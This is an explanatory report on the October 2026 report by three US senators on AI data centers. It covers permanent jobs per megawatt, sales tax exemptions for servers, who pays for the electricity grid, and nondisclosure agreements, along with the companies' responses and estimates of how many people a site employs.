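# The October 2026 Senate report on data center jobs and tax breaks

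## The investigation and who carried it out

In October 2026 the offices of three Democratic US senators, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, published a report on the data centers that technology companies are building for artificial intelligence. The senators accuse seven companies of misleading the public about the sites' costs and benefits for surrounding communities. *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026), published in TIME magazine on 8 October, was the first news story about the report. The main figure in Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*, published two days later, was 100 permanent jobs at a site that draws 100 megawatts of electricity.

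### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Card payments and video calls pass through them. Sites built for AI hold large numbers of GPUs (graphics processing units), the costly chips that do most of the computation for training and running AI models. The computers give off heat, so the building needs cooling, and some cooling methods use up water. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for members of Congress, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt US data center may consume roughly 2 million liters of water a day, averaged across cooling methods.

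The industry measures a site's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW. Floor area is a poor measure because the same hall can hold very different machines. Microsoft, one of the seven companies that replied to the senators in January 2026, wrote that the power each GPU needs had risen about 3.5 times in five years. Power also limits how many chips a site can run, and the local utility has to be ready to deliver it.

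Companies define a megawatt of capacity differently, which affects any count of jobs per megawatt. Digital Realty gave the senators its "IT capacity", the power available to the computers alone. A site takes more power than that from the grid because it also has to run cooling and other building systems. Equinix explained the usual measure of the gap, power usage effectiveness, which is total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The industry average in 2024 was 1.56, so a typical site drawing 100 MW from the grid had about 64 MW for computing. At the 1.09 that Google (2026) reported for its own large sites, the figure would be about 92 MW.

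The senators equate 100 MW with the electricity use of about 100,000 households. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower figure, about 80,000, which South Dakota's legislature has quoted. A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Divided among 100,000 households, that is 8,760 kilowatt-hours each, or a constant draw of exactly one kilowatt, which looks like a rounded assumption. Divided among 80,000, it is 10,950 kilowatt-hours each, which is closer to what an average American home uses. Either figure gives a sense of scale, but both assume that the site runs at full power all year, and a site that doesn't would match fewer homes.

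The 100 MW figure is more a convenient round number than a typical size. Equinix said its ordinary US sites average about 10 MW, with none above 35 MW. CoreWeave's 41 data centers had about 590 MW of active power in total, or about 14 MW each. By contrast, the campus Meta plans in Richland Parish, Louisiana, should draw 4,500 MW, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TIME article.

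### The seven companies

The senators wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. The first four build data centers for their own services, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell computing power to customers over the internet. CoreWeave sells computing power specifically for AI, often from buildings that other firms own.

Digital Realty and Equinix are closer to landlords. They provide space, electricity, cooling and security, and their customers bring the computers. Equinix told the senators that one of its shared buildings may have hundreds of customers, and that none of its data centers then in operation served only AI. It also runs larger sites, where one or a few customers may lease tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

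These differences make it harder to level the same charge at all seven. Tenants may employ some of the people who work at a landlord's site, so the landlord's staff count can understate the number of jobs there. Where tenants bring their own servers, a tax exemption on computing equipment benefits them directly and helps the landlord only by making the building easier to rent out.

### From electricity bills to jobs

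The inquiry was initially about electricity. The senators' first letters were dated 15 December 2025 and announced the next day. In *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role* (2025), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, they argued that utilities were spending billions of dollars on power plants and lines for data centers and recovering the money through household bills. They gave the companies until 12 January 2026 to answer.

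Belanger (2025) described the senators' questions in *Senators count the shady ways data centers pass energy costs on*. The senators asked each company for its projected energy use through 2030 and its estimate of the effect on regional utility costs. They asked what the company had done to keep its neighbors from bearing those costs, whether it had commissioned any impact studies, and how it could justify opposing a separate class of electricity rates for data centers. They also asked about lobbying spending and "tax deductions or other financial incentives" from city and state governments.

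Tax breaks were therefore part of the inquiry from the start, as one item on a long list about power. Jobs seem to have come in later. Neither the announcement from Warren's office nor Belanger's account of the letters includes a question about employment. The companies raised the subject in their replies. Amazon cited thousands of high-skilled jobs, Meta cited 3,800 construction jobs at three sites where work began in 2025, and CoreWeave cited hundreds of jobs in the communities where it operates. These answers may well have helped turn the senators' attention to how many of the jobs last.

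The replies are dated 12 to 16 January, and the senators released them on 22 January. In *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the senators claimed credit for several promises about paying for electricity but complained that the companies had left out their contracts with utilities, including the rates they pay. They said the investigation would continue.

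Several related efforts followed that are easy to confuse with this one. On 26 March Warren joined Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, in asking the federal Energy Information Administration to make data centers report their energy use every year (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Five days later Blumenthal wrote to utility regulators in all 50 states to ask about nondisclosure agreements, contracts in which officials promise to keep a developer's identity or plans secret (Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Investigates Big Tech's Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*).

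Two more inquiries came in late September. Almazora (2026), in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, reported that Senate Democrats had asked those four companies how much the 2025 Republican tax law had saved them. That question concerns federal tax deductions, while the exemptions in the October report are mainly state ones, which let data centers buy servers and GPUs without paying sales tax. In the House, Jamie Raskin of Maryland sent letters about nondisclosure agreements to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, according to Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026).

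Meanwhile, the three offices had continued their own inquiry. InternetUA describes further requests to the companies and interviews with employees, but gives no dates for them. By the end, the senators were asking about permanent staff, and several companies declined to give full figures. Press accounts call the investigation a year long, but a little under ten months passed between the first letters and the TIME article.

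Warren's press release is dated 9 October. Its headline, which Targeted News Service reproduced, is about costs the companies don't pay, nondisclosure agreements they will keep using and tax breaks they will keep seeking. It doesn't mention jobs, which led the coverage in Tom's Hardware.

### What the report's standing is

The report comes from the offices of three senators. Neither a committee nor the full Senate voted to adopt it, so it expresses only those three senators' conclusions. Tom's Hardware attributed the investigation to "the U.S. Senate", and TIME's headline called it a Senate investigation, but both descriptions overstate the report's official standing.

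The distinction matters because it determines who has to answer. In the Senate, committees and subcommittees hold the power to issue subpoenas, which are formal orders to testify or hand over documents. Depending on the committee's rules, issuing one requires the chair's decision, the agreement of the senior member from the other party, or a majority vote. A company that defies a valid subpoena risks contempt proceedings. The Senate can refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution or ask a federal court to order compliance.

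Senators acting on their own can't compel a company to respond. They can write letters, ask for interviews, and publish what they receive, along with a list of what they requested but didn't get. A company that ignores them breaks no law, though it may get bad publicity.

Blumenthal was the ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, one of the Senate's main investigative panels. The subcommittee has subpoena power, but the ranking member, who is the senior member from the minority party, does not control its subpoenas. Democrats were in the minority throughout the inquiry, so they would have needed Republican help to compel an answer.

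The inquiry was voluntary, and several of the January replies were late or limited in detail. Meta's letter is dated two days after the deadline, and Amazon's is dated four days after. CoreWeave answered several categories of detailed questions with a short summary for each category. Equinix offered aggregated and anonymized information, plus confidential briefings for the senators' staff. Google wrote that the prices in its contracts with utilities are confidential except when the law requires disclosure. A letter from three senators does not fall under that exception, though a committee subpoena probably would.

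The senators could not have obtained some of the missing information, and a company's refusal to provide a number is weak evidence that the number is embarrassing. The numbers they did get are also limited, because they come from companies that chose to answer, in letters not written under oath. The companies that didn't answer may well be different. This matters most for the ratio of one permanent job per megawatt, which is based on what only some of the seven companies told the investigators.

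### The election and public opinion

TIME published its article 26 days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, with control of both houses of Congress at stake. The inquiry was linked to electoral politics from its first week. In December 2025, *Senators Probe Data Centers' Role In Surging Power Prices*, an article in the real estate trade publication Bisnow, described Democrats and left-leaning groups as making data centers a priority issue for reaching voters. On the day the three senators announced their letters, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would push for a halt to the construction of AI data centers. The companies were campaigning too. Hours after the announcement, Amazon published a study it had paid for, which concluded that its data centers don't raise other people's bills. Meta had reportedly spent at least $5 million in a month on advertisements in which small-town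 residents credit data centers with economic recovery.

By all these accounts, public opinion had turned against the industry. Bisnow called it "cratering" and attributed the fall to worries about power prices and the environment. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, conceded that there was "a very bad connotation around data centers". Blumenthal's March letters, *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions* (2026), cited a developer that dropped a project in Porter County, Indiana, after protests. These are the judgments of reporters and interested parties, not poll results, so they are better evidence of the direction in which opinion moved than of how far it moved.

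NPR and Bisnow both found that discontent over data centers crosses party lines. For NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), published two and a half weeks before the TIME article, reporters visited places where the dispute was most heated and spoke to dozens of people. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told them that the opposition was a grassroots movement of both Republicans and Democrats, and that part of it came from fear of AI itself. A year before the election, Bisnow had reported that Republicans were as likely as Democrats to lead the fight against a local project, and that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had proposed limits. The partisan divide was sharper in Washington because the Trump administration was working to speed up construction, but the House still voted 417 to 3 in September for a bill on making large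 electricity users pay their own costs.

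## The senators' case

The three senators argue that communities get a bad deal from data centers. In their account, developers win approval and tax breaks by citing jobs, but most of those jobs are in construction and end once the site is built. At roughly one permanent worker per megawatt, a 100 MW site then employs about 100 people. The largest subsidy may be a state sales tax exemption for servers and GPUs, which residents seldom hear about. Households help pay for the site's power plants and lines, taxpayers go without the revenue, and secrecy keeps residents from weighing any of this. Warren's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, quotes the report as finding that the industry is "bulldozing local communities".

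The case depends more on whether developers would have come without the tax breaks, and whether households pay more because of them, than on the exact number of permanent jobs. Even 200 permanent jobs at a 100 MW site would be a steep fall from the nearly 1,300 construction jobs per site at Meta's projects. The state lost revenue to an exemption only if the project would have come anyway, and in that case the exemption gained it nothing, however many people work there.

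### Jobs as a selling point

According to InternetUA, the senators found that developers emphasize construction jobs when they ask for incentives, but that several withheld full figures on permanent staff.

In their January letters, the companies also emphasized construction jobs over permanent ones. Microsoft wrote that building its data centers creates thousands of jobs and that the finished sites employ "hundreds" of technicians, engineers and other professionals. Meta gave an exact number for construction jobs at its new sites but wrote only of "thousands" of operational jobs at its existing ones. Digital Realty described the demand for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers when it starts a project but gave no figure for its own permanent staff.

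These letters answered an inquiry about electricity, though, and none was an application for a tax break. To show that job promises win approvals, the senators would need the applications or records of what developers told county boards. Digital Realty came closest to conceding the point when it wrote that state incentives may be tied to hiring. But that also slightly weakens the senators' case, because where a state makes hiring a condition, an agency presumably has to count the jobs, and the developer can't rely on a vague promise.

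### One job per megawatt

The ratio of jobs to megawatts is the best-known number in the report, but its exact origin is unclear. Tom's Hardware, relying on TIME, attributed it to "a few companies" and reported one permanent position per megawatt of capacity. InternetUA attributed it to "some companies" and reported about one worker per megawatt of electricity demand. Neither outlet named the companies or quoted them.

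None of the seven January letters contains the ratio, so the companies must have supplied it later, in answer to further requests or in interviews. Only CoreWeave's letter allows even a rough comparison. Its "hundreds of jobs" at about 590 MW are about equally consistent with a third of a job, one job, or one and a half jobs per megawatt.

A company's own statement is stronger evidence here than on most disputed points. A developer that wants to look like a good employer has every reason to count jobs generously, and these companies still arrived at a low number. It is harder to establish what they counted, and that could change the result a good deal.

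The companies' megawatt figures may cover only the power available to the computers, not a site's total power. If so, a site drawing 100 MW from the grid would have between 64 and 92 permanent workers, depending on its efficiency.

Job figures also depend on who is considered a worker. A company may count only people on its own payroll and leave out guards, cleaners and technicians who work for contractors or tenants. *The Problem of Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a Google site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, as a data center where people work without benefits and are not direct employees.

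Staff numbers also may not rise in proportion to power. At one job per megawatt, an average Equinix building of 10 MW would have ten workers, enough to keep two people on duty around the clock, and the campus Meta plans in Louisiana would have 4,500. A permanent workforce of 4,500 would be large for a rural parish and would undercut the senators' complaint, but the figure is hard to believe. The ratio probably comes from sites of a narrower range of sizes and doesn't hold for much smaller or larger ones. The report's 100 MW site is hypothetical, and the senators calculated its 100 jobs by multiplying the ratio by the site's power.

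### The tax break on computers

According to InternetUA, the senators think developers may gain most from the sales tax exemption on computing equipment, and less from property tax cuts. They support this with an estimate that GPUs make up about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data center.

This is an inference from a cost estimate. It makes sense, because sales tax is a percentage of the price and the chips are very expensive. But the share of a project's cost spent on GPUs isn't enough to calculate the tax saved, which also depends on the state's tax rate, the purchases the state exempts, and how often the owner replaces the machines. The comparison with property tax also depends on local rates and how many years an abatement lasts.

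The claim that residents hear little about the exemption has some support, because the two kinds of tax break are granted differently. Google told the senators that developers generally negotiate property tax abatements with local governments during permitting and planning. Residents can, at least in principle, follow that process and complain to the officials involved. A sales tax exemption is usually a standing state law, and a county may have no say in it even when it costs the county revenue. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, makes this argument about Loudoun County, Virginia, where part of the 6% sales tax is local. It concludes that states in effect override local power to tax data centers.

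The companies' letters gave little information about their tax savings. The senators had asked about tax incentives, but Google's answer covered only real estate and personal property taxes. Amazon reported paying $542.9 million in property taxes in Virginia in 2024 but didn't mention how much any exemption had saved it. The exemptions themselves are public, but residents usually can't find out how much a particular company saves. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 37 states with laws that specifically exempt data centers from sales tax, as Common Dreams reported.

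### Electricity bills

The inquiry began with the claim that households pay for new power plants and lines through their bills. In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited Indiana Michigan Power, which expected to spend $17 billion on new power plants to meet data center demand in its region.

The evidence was thinner for the last step, in which the utility's spending reaches household bills. Warren's office wrote that utilities "appear" to recover these costs through residential bills, while the letters linked recent increases directly to data centers. The office also noted that household electric bills had risen 13% nationally since President Trump took office, but a national average can't show how much of the rise data centers caused. The letters cited a study, which Belanger quoted, in which electricity prices had risen by as much as 267% in five years in some areas. That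 figure is the top of a range.

By October the senators had more direct evidence from the companies' own answers. InternetUA reports that none of the seven agreed that it should pay for new energy infrastructure needed only because of its data centers. The companies were willing to cover the direct costs of serving their sites, but argued that new plants and lines could also benefit other customers. The senators also cite a power plant in Louisiana that the utility Entergy wants to buy and that analysts link to Meta's campus.

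The finding is a little surprising, because Google had written in January that it, "not local residents, pays for any new grid infrastructure required for our growth". Elsewhere in the letter, Google commits to paying for infrastructure "directly attributable" to that growth. Under either wording, a company could still argue that a particular plant would have been useful anyway. The senators want a rule that leaves less room for that argument. In January, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office had already rejected one proposed solution, a separate class of electricity rates for data centers, as insufficient on its own. If a company abandoned its site, other customers could still have to pay for the equipment the utility had built to serve it.

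### Secrecy

Finally, the senators argue that residents can't judge a deal whose terms they can't see. InternetUA reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft regularly sought nondisclosure agreements, and that these limited public scrutiny of arrangements on taxes, electricity rates and public infrastructure. The senators' evidence is mostly about the companies' conduct, and it is an inference that communities would have decided differently if the terms had been public.

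Some evidence supports the senators' claim about secrecy. In March, Blumenthal cited a Data Center Watch count of $64 billion in projects that developers had dropped or delayed, or that local authorities had stopped, amid local opposition. So communities that learn of a project in time can affect it, and developers have a reason to keep their plans quiet. But the same count shows that secrecy often fails, and it doesn't measure how many communities would have approved their projects with full information.

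### What the headlines made of it

Outlets differed in how strongly they worded the accusation. Popli's headline in TIME describes the investigation as "challenging" the industry's case, and according to the summary beneath it, the senators argue that major technology firms are misleading the public. InternetUA wrote that companies "may" be misleading people. Tom's Hardware used "accuses" in its headline, but wrote in the article that the findings suggest "some developers" have misled the public.

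In its headline, Tom's Hardware also presented the ratio as a fact about existing sites, describing "massive 100 MW sites" that create "only 100 jobs". In the article, 100 jobs is what a 100 MW development would have if the ratio held. The same headline has "companies" refusing to divulge data, but the article limits this to "many" companies. InternetUA reported that "several" companies declined to give comprehensive figures, so they may have given partial ones. InternetUA's narrower version is the safer reading, since some of the seven companies must have answered for the ratio to exist.

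The headline of Warren's press release, about unpaid costs and continued nondisclosure agreements, also went beyond the findings. According to InternetUA, the companies declined to accept a principle about who should pay, which is not an admission that they pay too little. Microsoft told the investigators that it would stop requiring nondisclosure agreements from local governments, and Amazon announced a similar policy. Only Google and Meta declined to do the same.

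### Who else makes the argument

Advocacy and research groups had made most of the senators' points in the year before the October report, often with more detailed numbers.

Consumer Federation of America (2025) contrasted the more than 1,500 construction workers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with the roughly 100 permanent jobs expected once it is built. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, calculated from state data that Virginia's data centers created one permanent job for every $13 million invested, compared with one for every $137,000 in other industries. It also applied Virginia's ratio of jobs to megawatts to the whole country and estimated that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data center jobs in 2024. CoreWeave put US capacity that year at around 25 GW, so the estimate would equal about 0.9 jobs per megawatt, close to the senators' figure.

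The AI Now Institute cited a report by Indiana Michigan Power in which data centers created 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. The utility expects to sell a lot of electricity to data centers and has little reason to make them look bad, so its figure deserves more weight than a campaigner's estimate.

The tax argument has similar support. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that the few states to have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents on each dollar of sales tax exemption. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) said Virginia and Georgia had given up more than a billion dollars in revenue over the last year, with very little local economic development in return.

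Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* argues that companies keep their projects secret because they know the public opposes them. It reports that seven in ten Americans oppose a local AI data center. *The data center debacle*, from IEEFA, an institute that studies energy finance, argues that nondisclosure agreements, lobbying for tax breaks and pressure for fast decisions form a pattern that should have aroused suspicion from the start.

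Most of these groups campaign for tighter limits on the industry, and they draw on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. Some of their figures come from state and utility records, which are better evidence.

### What the senators want done

InternetUA's summary of the report lists findings but no recommendations, though the senators had made their wishes fairly clear during the inquiry. In their December letters, they called for data centers to pay more of the cost of future energy use and grid upgrades upfront. Van Hollen introduced a bill to make data centers cover the cost of the energy they need. Warren and Hawley requested yearly energy reporting, warning that without such data local communities "are operating in the dark" (quoted in Senator Warren's office, 2026).

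A separate proposal from Ron Wyden, a fellow Democrat, goes further on tax but is not among the October report's recommendations. In an August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee, Wyden (2026) outlined a federal tax that would fall mainly on new data centers and proposed removing existing benefits he considers unnecessary. The money would help the communities and workers most affected by construction. Public Citizen called the plan an important first step.

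Van Hollen's bill and the reporting request deal with electricity. Neither would change the sales tax exemptions, which the three senators consider the most valuable tax break. State legislatures wrote those exemptions, and the decision to repeal or narrow them is mainly theirs.

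## The companies' case

The companies argue that permanent jobs are only a small part of what a data center brings to a community. They say it also brings years of construction work, business for suppliers and, above all, tax revenue. They add that states offer the tax breaks openly and that the country needs the computing capacity.

The companies made most of this case before the October report, in their January letters about electricity. They have made few direct replies to the report. According to InternetUA, Meta denied that its Louisiana project was to blame for the cost of the power plant Entergy wants to buy, which could add $8 to $13 a month to an average customer's bill. InternetUA reports no rebuttal from the other six companies, and neither does *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article published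 two weeks after the report. Google and Meta spoke to the Associated Press about openness and community relations but did not address the senators' figures. No company seems to have publicly disputed the ratio of one permanent job per megawatt, which some of them supplied.

### Construction work

The companies describe construction as a steady source of skilled work. Meta wrote that tens of thousands of tradespeople had built and retrofitted its data centers since 2011. Retrofits bring electricians and pipefitters back to finished buildings because new chips may need different power and cooling. Construction can also go on for many years on a campus that grows one building at a time. CoreWeave adds capacity in phases, and Amazon expects its total data center investment in Ohio to pass $23 billion by 2030.

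Building-trades unions have generally supported data center projects. Union electricians expect to move from site to site, so a job that ends when construction does is normal for them. The county's interests are different, because some of the workers may live elsewhere and the work stops when the last building is finished.

These points are a fair reply to the claim that construction jobs are worthless, but they don't address the senators' complaint that few jobs remain after construction.

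### Suppliers, contractors and training

The companies also point to workers who may not be on a site's own payroll. Meta included security staff and heating and cooling specialists among the jobs its sites support, and said its projects bring billions of dollars to American firms, including makers of fiber-optic cable and steel parts. CoreWeave mentioned local suppliers and service providers. Digital Realty said the industry supported 4.7 million jobs nationally in 2023, most of them outside data centers.

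Some of these workers, such as a contractor's guard who works at the site every day, should be included in any count of permanent jobs. Others, such as a factory worker making cable in another state, hold jobs that benefit the country but not the county that gave up tax revenue.

The companies also argue that the permanent jobs are good ones and open to local people. CoreWeave said it designed many roles for workers early in their careers or without a traditional background. Microsoft trains technicians through community colleges and vocational schools. Amazon reported hiring everyone in its latest group of pre-apprentices in Virginia but didn't say how many there were. Good pay and training make each job more valuable to the town but don't increase the number of jobs.

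### Tax revenue

The companies have a stronger case on taxes. A data center is very expensive property with few workers, so it can pay a county a lot in taxes while adding few children to the schools and few cars to the roads. Low staffing may even be an advantage for a local official who has to balance a budget.

Amazon gave the most detail. It paid $54.2 million in property taxes in 2024 across two rural Oregon counties, Morrow and Umatilla. It estimated that its taxes and fees equal 33% of Morrow County's tax base, a figure it took from a local newspaper article about community leaders' praise for data centers. CoreWeave wrote that long-term investment in data centers had let local governments pay for schools and emergency services without raising residents' taxes. Brookings, summarizing the arguments on both sides, notes that a single hyperscale campus (a very large site of the kind Amazon,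 Google and Microsoft build) can become one of a county's largest taxpayers.

This does answer the senators, because a site with 100 permanent workers could still be a good deal for its host if the revenue is large enough. But the companies report the tax they pay, not the tax they avoid, and the two may affect different governments. A county can gain substantially from property tax while the state loses sales tax on every server. A county that relies on one company for a third of its tax base also has less freedom to say no to it later.

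### Tax breaks that states offer

In their letters, the companies treat tax breaks as something governments choose to provide. Google described local programs "meant to incentivize investment". CoreWeave said it takes part in state and local development programs and meets their requirements. Digital Realty said it discusses incentive packages with governments when they would benefit both sides.

The companies' position rests on an argument about competition. Most states offer sales tax exemptions, so a company that declined one would pay more for its servers than a rival that took it, and a state that repealed its exemption might lose projects to a neighbor. If so, competition between states is to blame, and one company declining an exemption would do little to end it.

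The exemptions can also be defended on principle. Many economists think sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the equipment businesses use to produce it, and many states already exempt factory machinery. By that standard, exempting servers is ordinary tax treatment. The defense is weaker in a state that exempts a data center's computers but taxes the ones a dentist or bank buys.

The Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, opposes a proposal by Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden to stop certain AI data centers from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment from their federal taxable income. The foundation argues that this would draw arbitrary lines between companies and could drive AI investment, jobs and tax revenue overseas.

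The companies' own accounts of how they choose sites don't fit this argument very well. Equinix listed power, closeness to large cities, fiber lines, community engagement, local environmental factors and customer demand. Meta gave a similar list, in which only "a strong business climate" might cover taxes. Digital Realty did name cost. Microsoft wrote that many of its customers require their data to stay in the United States, so it could hardly move that business abroad.

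Competition explains why a company would take an exemption, but it doesn't show that the public got anything in return or that companies take only what they are offered. According to Levy and Huamani, the senators accuse the companies of aggressively seeking state and local tax breaks. Not everyone in the industry defends the practice. Drew Nations, a developer in North Carolina, told them that developers should give up "corporate welfare" such as property tax abatements, because residents resent it when giant companies get tax breaks and they don't.

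### Confidential information

Microsoft told the senators that publishing the energy use of individual sites could conflict with its contracts, expose trade secrets and create security problems for customers, including federal agencies. Equinix gave similar reasons. Google said that keeping its electricity prices secret protects competition and that regulators can still review them.

These are ordinary commercial concerns, and some are reasonable. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from how much power it has ordered at each site. A developer that names itself too early may also have to pay more for the land.

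The confidentiality claims in the January letters are about power, prices and customers, and are harder to extend to staff numbers. A site's total headcount would reveal little about how much work a company has automated or how many guards it employs, though a company could argue otherwise. Meta referred the senators to its website, which lists its US data centers with information about the jobs they support. The companies that gave investigators a ratio of staff to megawatts evidently didn't consider it too sensitive to share.

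### Landlords and their tenants

Equinix and Digital Realty have a better reason for an incomplete count. Tenants in their shared buildings, known as colocation centers, may send in their own technicians, and the companies may not know how many people work there regularly.

Digital Realty said its data centers are typically close to population centers, where a few dozen jobs are a tiny part of the labor market and nobody is likely to approve a project mainly for the jobs. A rural parish may expect much more from a single large AI campus, so the senators' complaint about job promises applies better to those campuses than to landlords like Digital Realty.

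The landlords may depend more on tax breaks. Site Selection, a trade magazine about where companies locate, reports that incentives equal roughly 62% of total investment at colocation sites but only about 2% of construction investment at hyperscale campuses. If that is right, Equinix and Digital Realty can argue much more plausibly than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that they can't afford to refuse a tax break.

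### The national interest

Several companies appealed to national security and rivalry with China. Amazon called the competition for AI leadership "an infrastructure race" in which data centers are "the scorecard", and said that more than 11,000 government agencies use its cloud services. Meta warned against ceding technological leadership to other countries. Microsoft wrote that American researchers, businesses and defense agencies need access to the most advanced GPUs. The companies that rent out data center space focused less on AI. Equinix, for example, named hospitals, banks and 911 call centers among its customers.

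Brookings reports that some supporters outside the companies go further, equating a pause in construction with surrendering technological leadership. President Trump also wants the sites built, though in October he urged companies to pay a "dividend" to people and communities if they want data centers to be popular.

This is a serious reply to anyone who, like Bernie Sanders, wants construction to stop, but it mostly doesn't address what the three senators said. The country may well need the capacity, but a county can still get a bad deal, and its residents can still be misinformed about the jobs. If the benefits are national, that is, if anything, a reason for the whole country to share the costs.

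### New promises to host communities

During 2026 the companies also began to change the terms they offer. Microsoft was early, announcing a five-point plan called "Community-First AI Infrastructure" after public anger over electricity bills. It said it would not ask towns to reduce its property taxes, and Levy and Huamani report that it has since named a couple of local tax breaks it will forgo. It also decided to stop requiring nondisclosure agreements. Together, these commitments went further than most of its rivals' offers at the time.

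By late October, some of the other companies had largely caught up. Google said it would pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of all its new campuses. Amazon published a "Data Center Commitment," promising to disclose more about energy and water use and to make its backup generators cleaner.

Accounts differ on Google's use of nondisclosure agreements. InternetUA reported on 9 October that the company was keeping them, but on 22 October Levy and Huamani listed it among the companies that had stopped requiring officials to sign them. Google may have changed its policy in between, or it may distinguish between requiring an agreement and asking for one. Meta said only that it was reviewing its use of the agreements.

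The companies' tax promises don't cover state sales tax exemptions, which the senators consider the most valuable. Google's pledge concerns taxes on real property, meaning land and buildings, so the company could keep it and still seek relief from local taxes on servers, or use a state sales tax exemption when it buys them. Microsoft's promises also concern local taxes. A company can therefore give up property tax abatements and still keep most of its tax savings on GPUs.

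Some companies are also offering money directly. Meta and Amazon each said they would spend $1 billion on host communities in the coming years, and Google expects its investments in local programs to reach $1 billion by the end of 2027. Meta's pledge is a big increase from the total of $58 million in grants to schools and nonprofits near its data centers that it reported in January. But the three pledges together, spread over several years, equal less than half a percent of the more than $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects this year. The company also decides who receives a grant and when to stop, whereas elected officials decide how to spend tax revenue.

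The Data Center Coalition, a trade association that includes the big technology companies, told Levy and Huamani that it had also spent more than $10 million on advertisements in 10 states. In an August memo, the Senate Republicans' campaign organization, a political ally of the industry, urged it to address "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one".

Opponents near planned sites were unimpressed. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group in rural Pennsylvania to fight a potential Amazon-backed project, called the company's commitments "propaganda". Kathryn Hoffman, who heads a Minnesota environmental group that has sued over two prospective Google data centers, said Google was doing more public relations but was no more willing to disclose the critical details of its plans.

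## How many people work at a data center once it is running

One permanent job per megawatt is a reasonable average for data centers already running, and may be a little low. It is too high for most of the very large campuses now planned. At two of them, the developers' promises come to one job for every six to nine megawatts. Staffing depends mostly on how many buildings a site has and how many posts must be filled day and night, and much less on how much electricity the computers draw.

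### What the staff do

Most of the work is maintenance. Technicians install servers and replace the parts that fail. Electrical and mechanical engineers look after transformers, backup generators, pumps and chillers, because the computers can shut down within minutes if they lose cooling. Guards control the entrances, and cleaners keep dust away from the machines. In a fact sheet about its Illinois sites, Microsoft (2025) also lists campus managers and people who train other staff. Microsoft says each building typically supports around 50 employees, who work in shifts around the clock.

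A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four full-time workers, and closer to five after allowing for holidays and sick leave. A data center with a staff of 50 therefore has about ten people in the building on average.

Company representatives gave the same number to Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programs for the legislature. They said a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, according to JLARC's December 2024 report, *Data Centers in Virginia*. About half work directly for the data center company or, in a shared building, for a tenant. The other half are contractors, such as electricians, pipefitters and guards, who work at the site full time.

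### Why jobs don't keep pace with power

JLARC's figures show that the number of jobs per megawatt depends heavily on the building. Virginia had about 63 million square feet of data centers drawing about 5,050 MW, or 80 watts per square foot. At that density, a 250,000-square-foot building with 50 workers draws about 20 MW and has 2.5 jobs per megawatt.

Eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draw far more power, about 1,200 MW in total, or 150 MW each. If each also had 50 workers, there would be one job for every three megawatts. The senators' ratio of one job per megawatt fits a building between these two in power use, with 50 workers and 50 MW.

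Many jobs, such as gate guard and control room operator, are needed once per building or site, however much power it uses. Newer chips also use more electricity each, so a building's power use can rise several times over without adding machines. A technician needs about as long to replace a ten-kilowatt server as a one-kilowatt server.

Liquid cooling and on-site power generation increase the need for workers, because someone has to maintain the extra pipes and pumps and run the power plant. Darrell West of Brookings told Skinner for *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026) that data centers now under construction provide many more jobs than those built years ago, because they are much larger. The number of workers per megawatt can still fall if capacity grows faster than staffing from older sites to newer ones.

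### Abilene's 100 jobs

The figure of about 100 permanent jobs at Abilene seems to come from an early and much smaller plan. Campaigners often compare it with the site's large construction workforce. In November 2024, Texas EDC (2024) reported a projected 100 jobs, 998,000 square feet of building and $3.4 billion of investment. Two months later, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the city's development corporation expected 100 jobs from the first phase alone, although the developers had guaranteed only 57.

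Estimates then rose as the project grew. Develop Abilene (2025), the corporation's own site, gave a minimum of 50 jobs per building, or 400 across eight buildings. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Oracle, one of the companies behind the project, expected 1,000 long-term jobs.

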